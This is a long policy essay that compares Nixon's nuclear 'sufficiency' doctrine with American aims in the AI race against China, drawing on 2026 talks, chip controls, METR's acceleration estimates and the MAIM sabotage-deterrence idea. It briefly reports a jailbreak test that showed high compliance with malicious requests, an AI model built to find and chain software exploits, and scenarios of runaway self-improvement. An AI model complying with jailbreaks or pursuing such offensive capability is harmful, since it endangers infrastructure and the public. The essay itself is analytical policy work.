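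In November 1985 Reagan met Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, in Geneva. Their joint statement is famous for the sentence that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also declared that neither country would seek military superiority. Reagan's party had promised voters superiority five years earlier, and he now renounced that goal more plainly than Nixon ever had in public.

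Some of Reagan's officials surely kept hoping for an advantage, as his targeting policy and missile defence plans suggest. But Reagan, the strongest advocate of superiority to become president since 1969, did not end the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. His successors signed further treaties with Moscow that set equal limits, up to New START in 2010.

### Policy towards Russia and China in 2025 and 2026

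New START expired in February 2026, and China's arsenal is growing fast. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The United States must therefore decide whether to match Russia and China separately or combined. Nixon touched on this question only briefly, when he asked how deterring China would affect the definition of sufficiency.

Joe Biden's administration leaned towards a view like Nixon's. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in 2023 that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors' combined nuclear forces to deter them. But the administration left the decision on a larger force to its successor.

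Donald Trump's second administration has used stronger language without setting a number. In its 2025 National Security Strategy, it said it wanted the world's most robust, credible and modern nuclear deterrent. The most modern deterrent could still be smaller than the Russian and Chinese forces combined. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 treats modernising the arsenal as indispensable, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. In March, Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear deterrence, told a House subcommittee that American strategy was "at a critical inflection point". Lopez (2026), in *Department leader says nuclear triad must be upgraded to meet dual threat*, reports that he was arguing for upgraded forces to deter two rivals that would soon both be near-peers.

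Elbridge Colby, who is leading a review of nuclear strategy, made the clearest statement near Omaha on 5 August 2026. He said that because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) notes that Washington has traditionally refused Chinese requests to acknowledge mutual vulnerability, and that Colby came close to acknowledging it. Neither he nor Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of American strategic forces, said whether the United States would deploy more strategic weapons to match the growing number of targets in Russia and China.

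Colby's reasoning is closer to Foster's than to the reasoning behind the 1969 criteria. He wants limited options for a regional war because a president might refuse to order a strategic attack whose consequences were out of proportion to the issue. In written testimony from September, published in Klippenstein's *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026), he said the Pentagon was increasing the president's nuclear options. NBC News reported that the review would also put less weight on damage limitation, which has been the main requirement tying the size of the American force to the number of enemy weapons.

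Arms control advocates support half of this. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that without damage limitation the United States would have no plausible reason to expand its arsenal whenever Russia or China did. It strongly opposes new tactical weapons, which have shorter range and smaller yield and are meant for the battlefield. Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, made the same objection in a 24 November letter to the defense secretary, writing that leaders might see such weapons as more "usable" (quoted in Wilkins, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*, 2026).

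Some Republicans object to the other half. A congressional staffer told NBC that it was hard to imagine a study more out of line with Trump's promise to make the nuclear deterrent "great again". Congress has already paid to reopen missile tubes on submarines and ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on Minuteman III, a missile first deployed under Nixon in 1970. These steps would let a president increase the deployed force fairly quickly, but they do not commit him to a force of any particular size.

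Nixon's term has also come back, though not as official policy. In *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency*, Lyons (2026), an Air Force major, asks what forces the country would need if Russia and China both caused a crisis at once. He judges forces by what they must do, as Nixon did, and rejects outnumbering rivals for its own sake. He complains that words such as "sufficient" mean little until somebody ties them to explicit requirements. His version of sufficiency includes a nuclear cruise missile for submarines and about 145 of the new B-21 bombers, compared with a stated minimum of 100. He considers that a first step and wants the Air Force to plan for 288.

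## What the United States should aim for in AI: dominance or a lead it can afford to lose

American AI policy resembles American nuclear policy before 1969. The United States is ahead of its main rival, now China, and its government has made staying ahead the goal. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". The administration wrote that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance", and that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes these lines to dispute them.

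AI dominance here means an unchallenged lead over China. The alternative is near-parity, where China's AI is close enough to America's that Washington cannot use its lead to dictate terms. Participants in the American debate disagree about whether the United States can prevent near-parity without giving up too much, and about how much the country would lose if it could not, though few want near-parity for its own sake.

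### What Washington says it wants

Officials mostly defend the goal by describing what would happen if China led. Vice President JD Vance has warned that if the United States paused AI development to work on safety, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was saying that "nothing else would matter" if China won, a remark reported two weeks before a summit (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

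Strictly speaking, these are reasons not to fall behind. A government willing to accept a close rival would share them, as Nixon did in 1970 when he set out to prevent Soviet superiority without claiming superiority for the United States.

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, went further when he ordered the armed forces to build AI into a range of military systems. He said that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Both parties in Congress also talk of a race. Arbel and Tokson quote Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who wants to out-innovate China instead of regulating American developers, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, who fears that a country behind in AI will be behind "everywhere".

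The administration's wider strategy is less combative. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, complain that the AI Action Plan mentions China only twice. They also object to the 2026 National Defense Strategy, in which the Pentagon hoped for "a decent peace" on terms favourable to Americans but acceptable to China. A government seeking terms China can accept is not obviously seeking the power to dictate them, so dominance may mean less in practice than it does in the plan.

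### The talks of 2026

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing, their delegations discussed guardrails for the most powerful models and a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting them. Bessent said at the time that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that Beijing wanted to talk because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

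On 20 September, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each country warn the other of serious AI incidents. The discussions left out American export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week, both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

The United States and China gave their AI talks different names. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has told the United Nations that American government documents will say "super intelligence" instead. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints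 both announcements, which otherwise nearly match. The American name is misleading because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person, and the talks cover the models that exist now.

China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The AI talks have so far shared an agenda with tariffs and investment, whereas each side in the 1969 nuclear talks had a delegation that worked only on arms control. However, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the Washington summit also produced a promise of faster work on military crisis communications.

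In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, but that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. He described the dialogue partly as a way to prevent misunderstanding, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

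In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The leaders were warm towards each other but did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The next day, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the détente. Officials expected the two men to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

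The meetings have not changed the American goal. Trump accepted the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A warning channel does not require the two sides to be equal. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in 1963, when the American nuclear lead was still enormous.

### What Beijing says it wants

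Chinese leaders say their aim is cooperation, and in the talks they have not publicly asked for parity. According to the Chinese account of the September meeting, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan 2026, *'Always under human control'*). In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, along with an action plan for global governance and technology sharing.

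China's domestic plans are more ambitious. In 2017 the State Council set a goal for the country to reach a world-leading level in AI by 2030 and become the main centre of AI innovation. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reports that Beijing has since put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. It adds that Chinese military strategists see AI as a way to catch up with the American armed forces and eventually surpass them.

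Leadership need not mean having the best model, however. Under its AI+ Initiative, the Chinese government concentrates on getting AI into factories, services and the state. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND research institute, Mazarr writes that, according to most reports on official Chinese thinking, Chinese experts consider the spread of AI through the economy as important as the power of the best models and do not see a moment of strategic defeat approaching.

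This account is secondhand, and Mazarr warns that the mood could change. But if it is accurate, each country could believe it was winning by its own measure, much as American and Soviet officials in 1969 could each point to a type of weapon in which their side led.

Dodge and Hochberg think China is interested in global rules because it wants to slow everyone down while it catches up, and that it intends to cheat. The first claim is hard to reconcile with Xi's behaviour in September, when he and Trump both rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to slow development (*Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi*, Al Jazeera, 2026). If China were behind and wanted a general slowdown, Xi might have welcomed those calls.

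### The case for a lead of one to two years

The most detailed argument for a large lead is in the paper Anthropic published on 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing. The paper describes two versions of the world in 2028.

In the first version, the United States and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies write the rules for AI. Washington made this possible by closing loopholes in its chip controls and stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs of better ones). Democracies have also adopted AI faster. In the second version, Washington does none of this. Chinese companies catch up with American ones and perhaps overtake them, and authoritarian governments shape the rules and use the best models to automate repression.

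The plan depends on chips. American and allied companies design and make the most advanced ones, and China cannot yet make enough of its own. Anthropic thinks Chinese laboratories have stayed within months of the frontier through talent, smuggled or rented chips, and distillation. If Washington stopped the chip smuggling and rentals and the distillation, the gap should widen. The company also expects a lead in chips to compound, because a laboratory with more computing power can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and AI does a growing share of this research.

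Anthropic gives three reasons for wanting the lead, and they are not equally strong. One is that dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI may remove that need. This is a serious danger, but an American lead would do little about it inside China. The Chinese government already uses AI to censor and track its citizens, and it does not need the world's best system to read every message. A lead would matter more in other countries, where governments could choose between American and Chinese systems.

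The military argument for a lead is better. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into an attack. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. Even a lead of a few months therefore has a clear defensive use. But this argument supports only a lead long enough to make the repairs, which may not take two years.

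The remaining reason is that in a close race, companies would release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic has some evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When the American government tested models using a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

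But a lead over China would not remove the pressure on American companies, because they also race each other. Arbel and Tokson observe that the laboratories trade places on the performance rankings every month. Even if China were two years behind, OpenAI and Google would still be close behind Anthropic or ahead of it.

Anthropic would also profit from what it recommends. Chip controls restrain its Chinese competitors, a ban on distillation protects its products from copying, and faster adoption of American AI would bring it more customers. That does not make its argument wrong, but a government should discount it a little, as McNamara did when each armed service argued for more of its own weapons.

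The two scenarios also do not treat a narrow American lead separately, though it is the case that matters most here. Anthropic's bad outcome combines a China that is close behind with a China that has overtaken the United States. Most of the harm it describes, such as authoritarian governments setting the world's rules, belongs to the second situation. An American willing to accept a close rival could agree that falling behind would be terrible and still ask what is so bad about being only six months ahead.

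### Denying China the means

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish research institute in Virginia, want more than a lead of a year or two. They call for "technical overmatch and escalation dominance", meaning superior weapons and the ability to win a conflict at any level of violence. They say the United States should go as fast as possible and, with its allies, cut off China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from advanced chips, cloud computing, software, designs and skilled people.

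They reject any treaty on AI. During the Cold War, they write, the Soviet Union cheated on arms agreements while American institutions made sure the United States complied. They also cite Germany's violations of the Versailles treaty, and Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which spread nuclear knowledge that some countries later used for weapons.

Their argument about verification does not depend on anyone's view of Soviet conduct. The 1972 agreements limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. AI depends on computing time, engineers, electricity and the files that contain a trained model, and an inspector cannot easily count or cap these. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon. (The authors disclose that Claude wrote most of this part of their article, which they then edited.)

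This is a good objection to an AI version of SALT but a much weaker one to an AI version of sufficiency, because a country can decide how much it needs without signing an agreement. Nixon adopted his criteria before the nuclear talks opened. He still needed reliable estimates of Soviet forces, and Washington would similarly need to know roughly what Chinese models could do.

The article's evidence also weakens its own proposal. To show how hard enforcement is, Dodge and Hochberg cite three men charged in Singapore over servers containing restricted chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services. These are failures of American export controls, the tool Dodge and Hochberg want to rely on. They reply that Washington has never enforced the controls rigorously, which is plausible but doesn't show how much better it could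 do.

Dodge and Hochberg expect the advantage to fade even with good enforcement. They cite estimates that the "half-life" of the West's control over key technologies is five to ten years. If that means the advantage halves in that time, the United States would have between a quarter and a half of today's advantage after ten years. Dodge and Hochberg do not say what a government that followed their advice should do next.

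They also say little about how China would respond. In 1969 the Pentagon asked how the Soviet Union would respond to a larger American force and found that the response could cancel nearly all the benefit. Anthropic does consider China's response and sees little evidence that its effort to make its own chips will challenge the American lead. That forecast concerns an industry with enormous state support, and McNamara was just as confident in his forecast about Soviet missiles in 1965.

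### Living with a close rival

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under Joe Biden, thinks dominance is out of reach for both countries. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, he writes that Washington is treating AI as it treated the space race and the nuclear build-up, as a contest with one finish line and one winner. That description fits the space race better than the nuclear build-up, which neither side could finish.

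Arbel and Tokson, who teach law at the universities of Alabama and Utah, similarly argue that the AI competition has no finish line. That argument is weak by itself, because Anthropic also says there is no finish line, and a lead can be worth holding in a contest that never ends. Their more interesting claim is that a lasting victory would require the United States to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They think officials should tell the public if they have that in mind. Packard had said much the same about nuclear dominance in 1969.

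The paper also argues that when the leader speeds up, it helps the follower. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, and kept quiet about how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach succeeded, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model too. Export controls could not have kept that information from China.

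Arbel and Tokson concede that some technologies do not leak. For decades, other countries have failed to copy stealth aircraft or the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips, because making them requires huge investment and skills that are hard to write down. This concession considerably helps Anthropic's case, since the chipmaking machines are one of the main things China lacks. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether the next advances will come from computing power or from ideas, which spread much faster.

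Recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for Arbel and Tokson. If AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, a small lead might grow instead of shrinking. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every six months, so that a country 12 months ahead is four times as capable as its rival. If AI researchers shorten the doubling time to three months in both countries and the follower stays 12 months behind, the leader is sixteen times as capable. Arbel and Tokson answer that returns usually diminish and that chips, factories and electricity will limit progress. They may be right, but a government that accepted near-parity on this basis would be taking a large risk.

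They want the United States to keep its lead, which they value as they would a lead in any other major industry, and they support investment in chip design, factories and power. But they object to pursuing the lead regardless of the consequences. They argue that Washington should regulate AI by weighing costs and benefits, as it does with drugs and cars, seek agreements on safety and military uses, and compete to offer the safest and most reliable systems as well as the most capable. They also fear that a country facing a rival on the verge of a superweapon might attack first, possibly with nuclear weapons.

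Mazarr starts from that last danger. He proposes "Resilient Equilibrium" as an alternative to deterring a rival with threats to sabotage its AI projects. The United States would formally promise not to attack China's AI programme and show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that Beijing would not expect to be subjugated. It would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make American society much harder to damage.

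Resilience is the most important part. Washington would disperse and harden its data centres, strengthen cybersecurity, protect power and water systems, and prepare people to cope when services fail. Mazarr explains why by comparison with the Cold War, when, in his view, peace depended on guaranteed retaliation, since neither side could disarm the other. He wants the United States to keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to get away with using superintelligence against it.

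Mazarr's proposal is the closest of these to sufficiency, although he does not mention Nixon. He judges American AI by whether the country could withstand an attack and respond, and he asks for rough equality with China where others ask for dominance. He also shares Nixon's difficulty with reassurance, because American officials would have to keep building their best systems while convincing Beijing that they did not intend to use them for a disarming attack.

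Mazarr's argument depends on superintelligence arriving slowly and unevenly, through many small steps, so that no single breakthrough lets one country disarm the other. The unevenness seems right, since Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking and nobody suggests it was an equal leap in manufacturing. The slowness is more doubtful, because defenders had months, not years, to repair their software after that leap. Mazarr expects discoveries to take years to become useful products, which is more convincing for factories than for cyberattacks.

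### When China would bargain

Anthropic and Bessent think a big American lead makes China more willing to discuss safety. *Before parity*, an essay China Books Review published shortly before the Beijing summit, takes nearly the opposite view. It compares China to the Soviet Union and argues that the history of nuclear weapons suggests Beijing will not negotiate credibly about governance and control until it has comparable capabilities.

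The essay calls for "restrained advantage", in which the United States keeps its lead without exploiting it and uses the time to establish rules that will still apply when the lead is gone. It does not recommend helping China catch up. It cites an estimate by Anthropic's founder that Chinese and open-source developers could match Mythos within six to twelve months, which would leave little time to establish those rules.

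Under the proposed rules, both countries would refrain from cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. When a new model crossed an agreed threshold of capability, its owner would allow a pause for others to repair their defences, and China would promise to do the same if it ever moved ahead. Washington might also let a few important Chinese companies have their software tested with Mythos. Anthropic's engineers would do the testing, and use of the model would be capped. In return, China would have to show restraint, and any deeper cooperation would depend on measurable changes in its hacking.

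This is the only proposal that explicitly plans for the lead to end. It also identifies a danger of dominance that Anthropic largely ignores, which is that China has more reason to sabotage American AI the further behind it believes it is. But it would require a great deal from both governments. The United States would immediately give up some of the benefit of its lead in exchange for a Chinese promise that would matter only later, when China was strong enough to break it.

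The Cold War record supports the essay only in part. In 1963, when the Soviet Union was far behind, it and the United States agreed to set up a hotline and to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They did not agree to limit their missiles until the Soviet Union had caught up. A weaker country may well agree to reduce dangers that both sides fear but refuse limits that would keep it weaker.

The 2026 talks fit that pattern so far. China, which is behind in AI, has accepted a dialogue and a channel for reporting accidents. Neither country has agreed to limit what it builds, and the September discussions did not cover the chip controls that do most to preserve the American lead.

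## Whether sufficiency could be defined for AI

Most people in the American debate argue about how far ahead of China the United States should be in AI, and few say how much would be enough. Bauschard (2026) comes close in *The Race to What?*, where he writes that democracies need enough technological, economic and military capability to deter aggression and defend themselves. He also asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long.

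Nixon's officials could roughly answer similar questions about missiles because of several facts about nuclear weapons. Past a certain number, more warheads did little more damage. Enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to retaliate. The Soviet Union could cancel an American gain by building more weapons of its own. Planners could count silos by satellite, and silos took long enough to build that planners could look years ahead. A standard of sufficiency for AI would need similar facts or something to replace them.

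### How far behind China is

Chinese models score close to American ones on general tests. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. China Daily is owned by the Chinese state, but an independent index showed a similar result that month. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, fourth in the world and three points behind the best American model, according to 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격* (2026) in South Korea's Electronic Times. American companies released stronger models within weeks, so the ranking was soon out of date.

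CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated in a 2026 report that China would need 3 to 12 months to catch up, which a percentage on a test does not show. Huxiu published the report in Chinese translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

The gap in hacking ability was much wider in the summer. British and American government institutes tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes one of their tests, which gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a complete attack. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent. Three months later, however, a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, came second in a different cybersecurity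 ranking, according to 박.

China is furthest behind in computing power. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that it had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, put Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI expected Huawei to produce about 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia.

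An American official can therefore truthfully say that China has nearly caught up in models and that it is far behind in chips. In 1969 an official could have said much the same about Soviet ICBMs and Soviet warheads.

The two gaps can differ so much because a model's ability depends on more than chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued on 4 December that algorithmic progress, or better methods that get more out of the same computing power, has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. A country with fewer chips can still make much progress with good methods, which are easier to copy than chip factories. But Kaplan also called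 computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Whether a small lead would grow

A six-month lead in AI could be trivial or enormous, depending on how much the technology advances in that time. If AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the country slightly ahead might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. Near-parity would then be unstable. But if Chinese developers can reproduce every American advance within months, the United States cannot stay dominant for long, whatever it spends.

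The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

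That estimate is shaky. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders have to take the conclusion partly on trust.

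OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. In November the company published the log-perplexity of 13 models. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, it falls as much in six months as it previously did in three and a half years. But log-perplexity covers only the first stage of training. As Kaplan points out, models learn to solve science problems and write code in a later stage.

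Doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in how fast researchers work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of discovery without more experiments takes nine times the labour. Cotra also allows for easy ideas running out, and guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

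The same model can be used to estimate roughly how much China's chip shortage should slow it. With equally good researchers and a twenty-fifth of the computing power for experiments, a country would find improvements at a fifth of the American rate. Chinese developers have plainly done better than that. Part of the reason is that they also have Nvidia chips, so Huawei's output understates the computing power they can use. They have probably also learned a good deal from published research and American AI models. If so, Washington could slow them by cutting off some of that help, as Anthropic recommends, though it could hardly cut off published research.

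Some researchers doubt that acceleration can continue on software alone, partly because many new algorithms help only in very large training runs, so a laboratory without more chips would gain less from them. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts this point but thinks the effect is small because of how companies probably measure their progress. He wants them to publish data that would test this.

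The evidence that capabilities spread quickly is more direct. Chinese models narrowed the gap with American models on public tests during the same year in which METR thinks Anthropic doubled its pace. A growing American lead should have shown up by now, unless it lies in models the companies have not released. The tests may also hide it if the best American models already answer nearly every question correctly, since a Chinese model could then match their scores while remaining less capable.

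Both sides could be right. Suppose China reproduces every American advance after exactly six months. If AI doubles the pace of progress, that six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old pace, and if AI makes progress ten times as fast, it equals five years. The United States could be unable to stop China from catching up and still have a large advantage for half a year. That might be long enough to break into a rival's networks, but probably not to build a new kind of army.

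### Whether the nuclear conditions hold

In 1969 a larger American force would have added little to deterrence, because the planned one could already destroy so much. The benefit of some uses of AI may level off in the same way, since a country that can shut down a rival's power grid gains little from a second way to do it.

Defence does not level off like this. A warhead built in 1965 could still destroy a city in 1975, but a hacking system may be useless once the other side's newer AI has repaired the flaws the system exploits. How much AI the United States needs for its security therefore depends on how good China's AI is. This is a serious problem for any standard of sufficiency, because Nixon adopted one mainly to stop measuring American forces against Soviet ones.

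Packard's calculation in 1969 assumed that the Soviet Union could match an American build-up. China can match the United States in models but not yet in chips. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. But Washington could narrow the gap by selling China chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. So the argument that persuaded Packard's officials, that the rival would erase any American lead, is weaker for AI as long as the export controls work.

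Some of what matters, such as computing power, can be estimated from satellite images. Cottier and Bye bought commercial images of the data centres at Horinger, identified the cooling units on each building and estimated how much heat they could remove. From this they worked out roughly how much power the computers inside could use. They left out one zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Blurred colours on some of the fans suggested that the fans were turning and the buildings were in use.

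They still had to infer from Huawei's sales which chips were inside, and the top of their range is nearly four times the bottom, whereas in Smith's 1969 estimate of the Soviet ICBM launchers under construction, the top was only about a quarter above the bottom. A satellite also can't show what the chips are doing. If Kaplan is right about algorithms, two identical data centres could produce very different models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic acknowledges that the world cannot see what happens inside AI companies, and proposes to publish figures on how much of its research is done by AI and how it divides its computing power.

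American officials can test many of the best Chinese models directly because Chinese companies release them for anyone to download. Their predecessors had no such access to Soviet missiles like the SS-9. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to Huxiu. These assessments would not cover models that China kept secret, and testing is itself becoming more difficult, as METR's staff warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

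The speed of change in AI may be the biggest obstacle. In 1969 Packard's analysts could usefully study a hypothetical war in 1978, although their forecasts of Soviet missiles were often wrong. If Bloomberg Intelligence and China Daily were measuring the same thing, the gap between American and Chinese models halved between June and October 2026, which is less time than Nixon's officials took to write down what sufficiency meant.

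It is also harder to show that a country has stopped advancing in AI than that it has stopped adding missiles. When McNamara stopped at 1,054 ICBMs, the Soviet Union could see that the United States was digging no more silos. An AI company that agreed to stop training stronger models could keep discovering better methods and use them all later. Rivals could steal the unused discoveries, or a company could break the limit and catch up very quickly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on log-perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) raises this objection to his idea but supports it anyway because it would gain time.

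Under a policy of sufficiency, the United States could risk stopping because it could restart quickly if China raced ahead. But China would know that too, and would have little reason to believe that the Americans had really stopped.

### What could replace the second strike

A country with far better AI than its rival would still face nuclear retaliation unless it could find the rival's submarines and missiles or disable the systems that command them. Anyone who predicts that AI will give a country a decisive strategic advantage should therefore explain how that country would prevent retaliation. This may be possible. The US Navy secretly became very good at tracking Soviet submarines in the 1970s, and better AI might help a navy do the same again.

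Even if nuclear retaliation remains possible, it is not a believable answer to every attack. A president is unlikely to start a nuclear war because Chinese software has shut down hospitals in Ohio. Near-parity in AI would be safer if something else deterred such attacks.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence based on sabotage. They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. Because AI projects are vulnerable to interference, a country that tried to get superintelligence for itself would have to expect its rivals to disable the project, covertly if they could and by physical attack as a last resort. Knowing this, it would not try. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as a situation that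 may soon exist between major powers, not as a recommendation to attack anyone.

A mutual threat of this kind would at least have the merit of slowing both countries down, whereas in a race each tries to speed up and to slow the other, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the threat could arise by default, because governments might fear either a rival's success or a dangerous system that the rival could not control. Its historical precedents include cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, but neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas both China and the United States could.

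Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND have made the most thorough case against MAIM. They think the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also see no obvious point at which a government should attack, and doubt that intelligence would be good enough to justify starting a war. A country that moved fast enough might reach superintelligence before anyone struck, and then be able to prevent an attack. Each government would also watch the other with growing suspicion, and one might attack because it had misread what it saw.

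METR's experience at Anthropic strongly supports their doubt about intelligence. Its team had the company's cooperation, access to internal data and 11 weeks, and still could not say whether the pace of progress had risen by a tenth or almost tripled. A spy agency assessing a hostile country's laboratories would know much less, and would have to advise a president on whether to bomb them.

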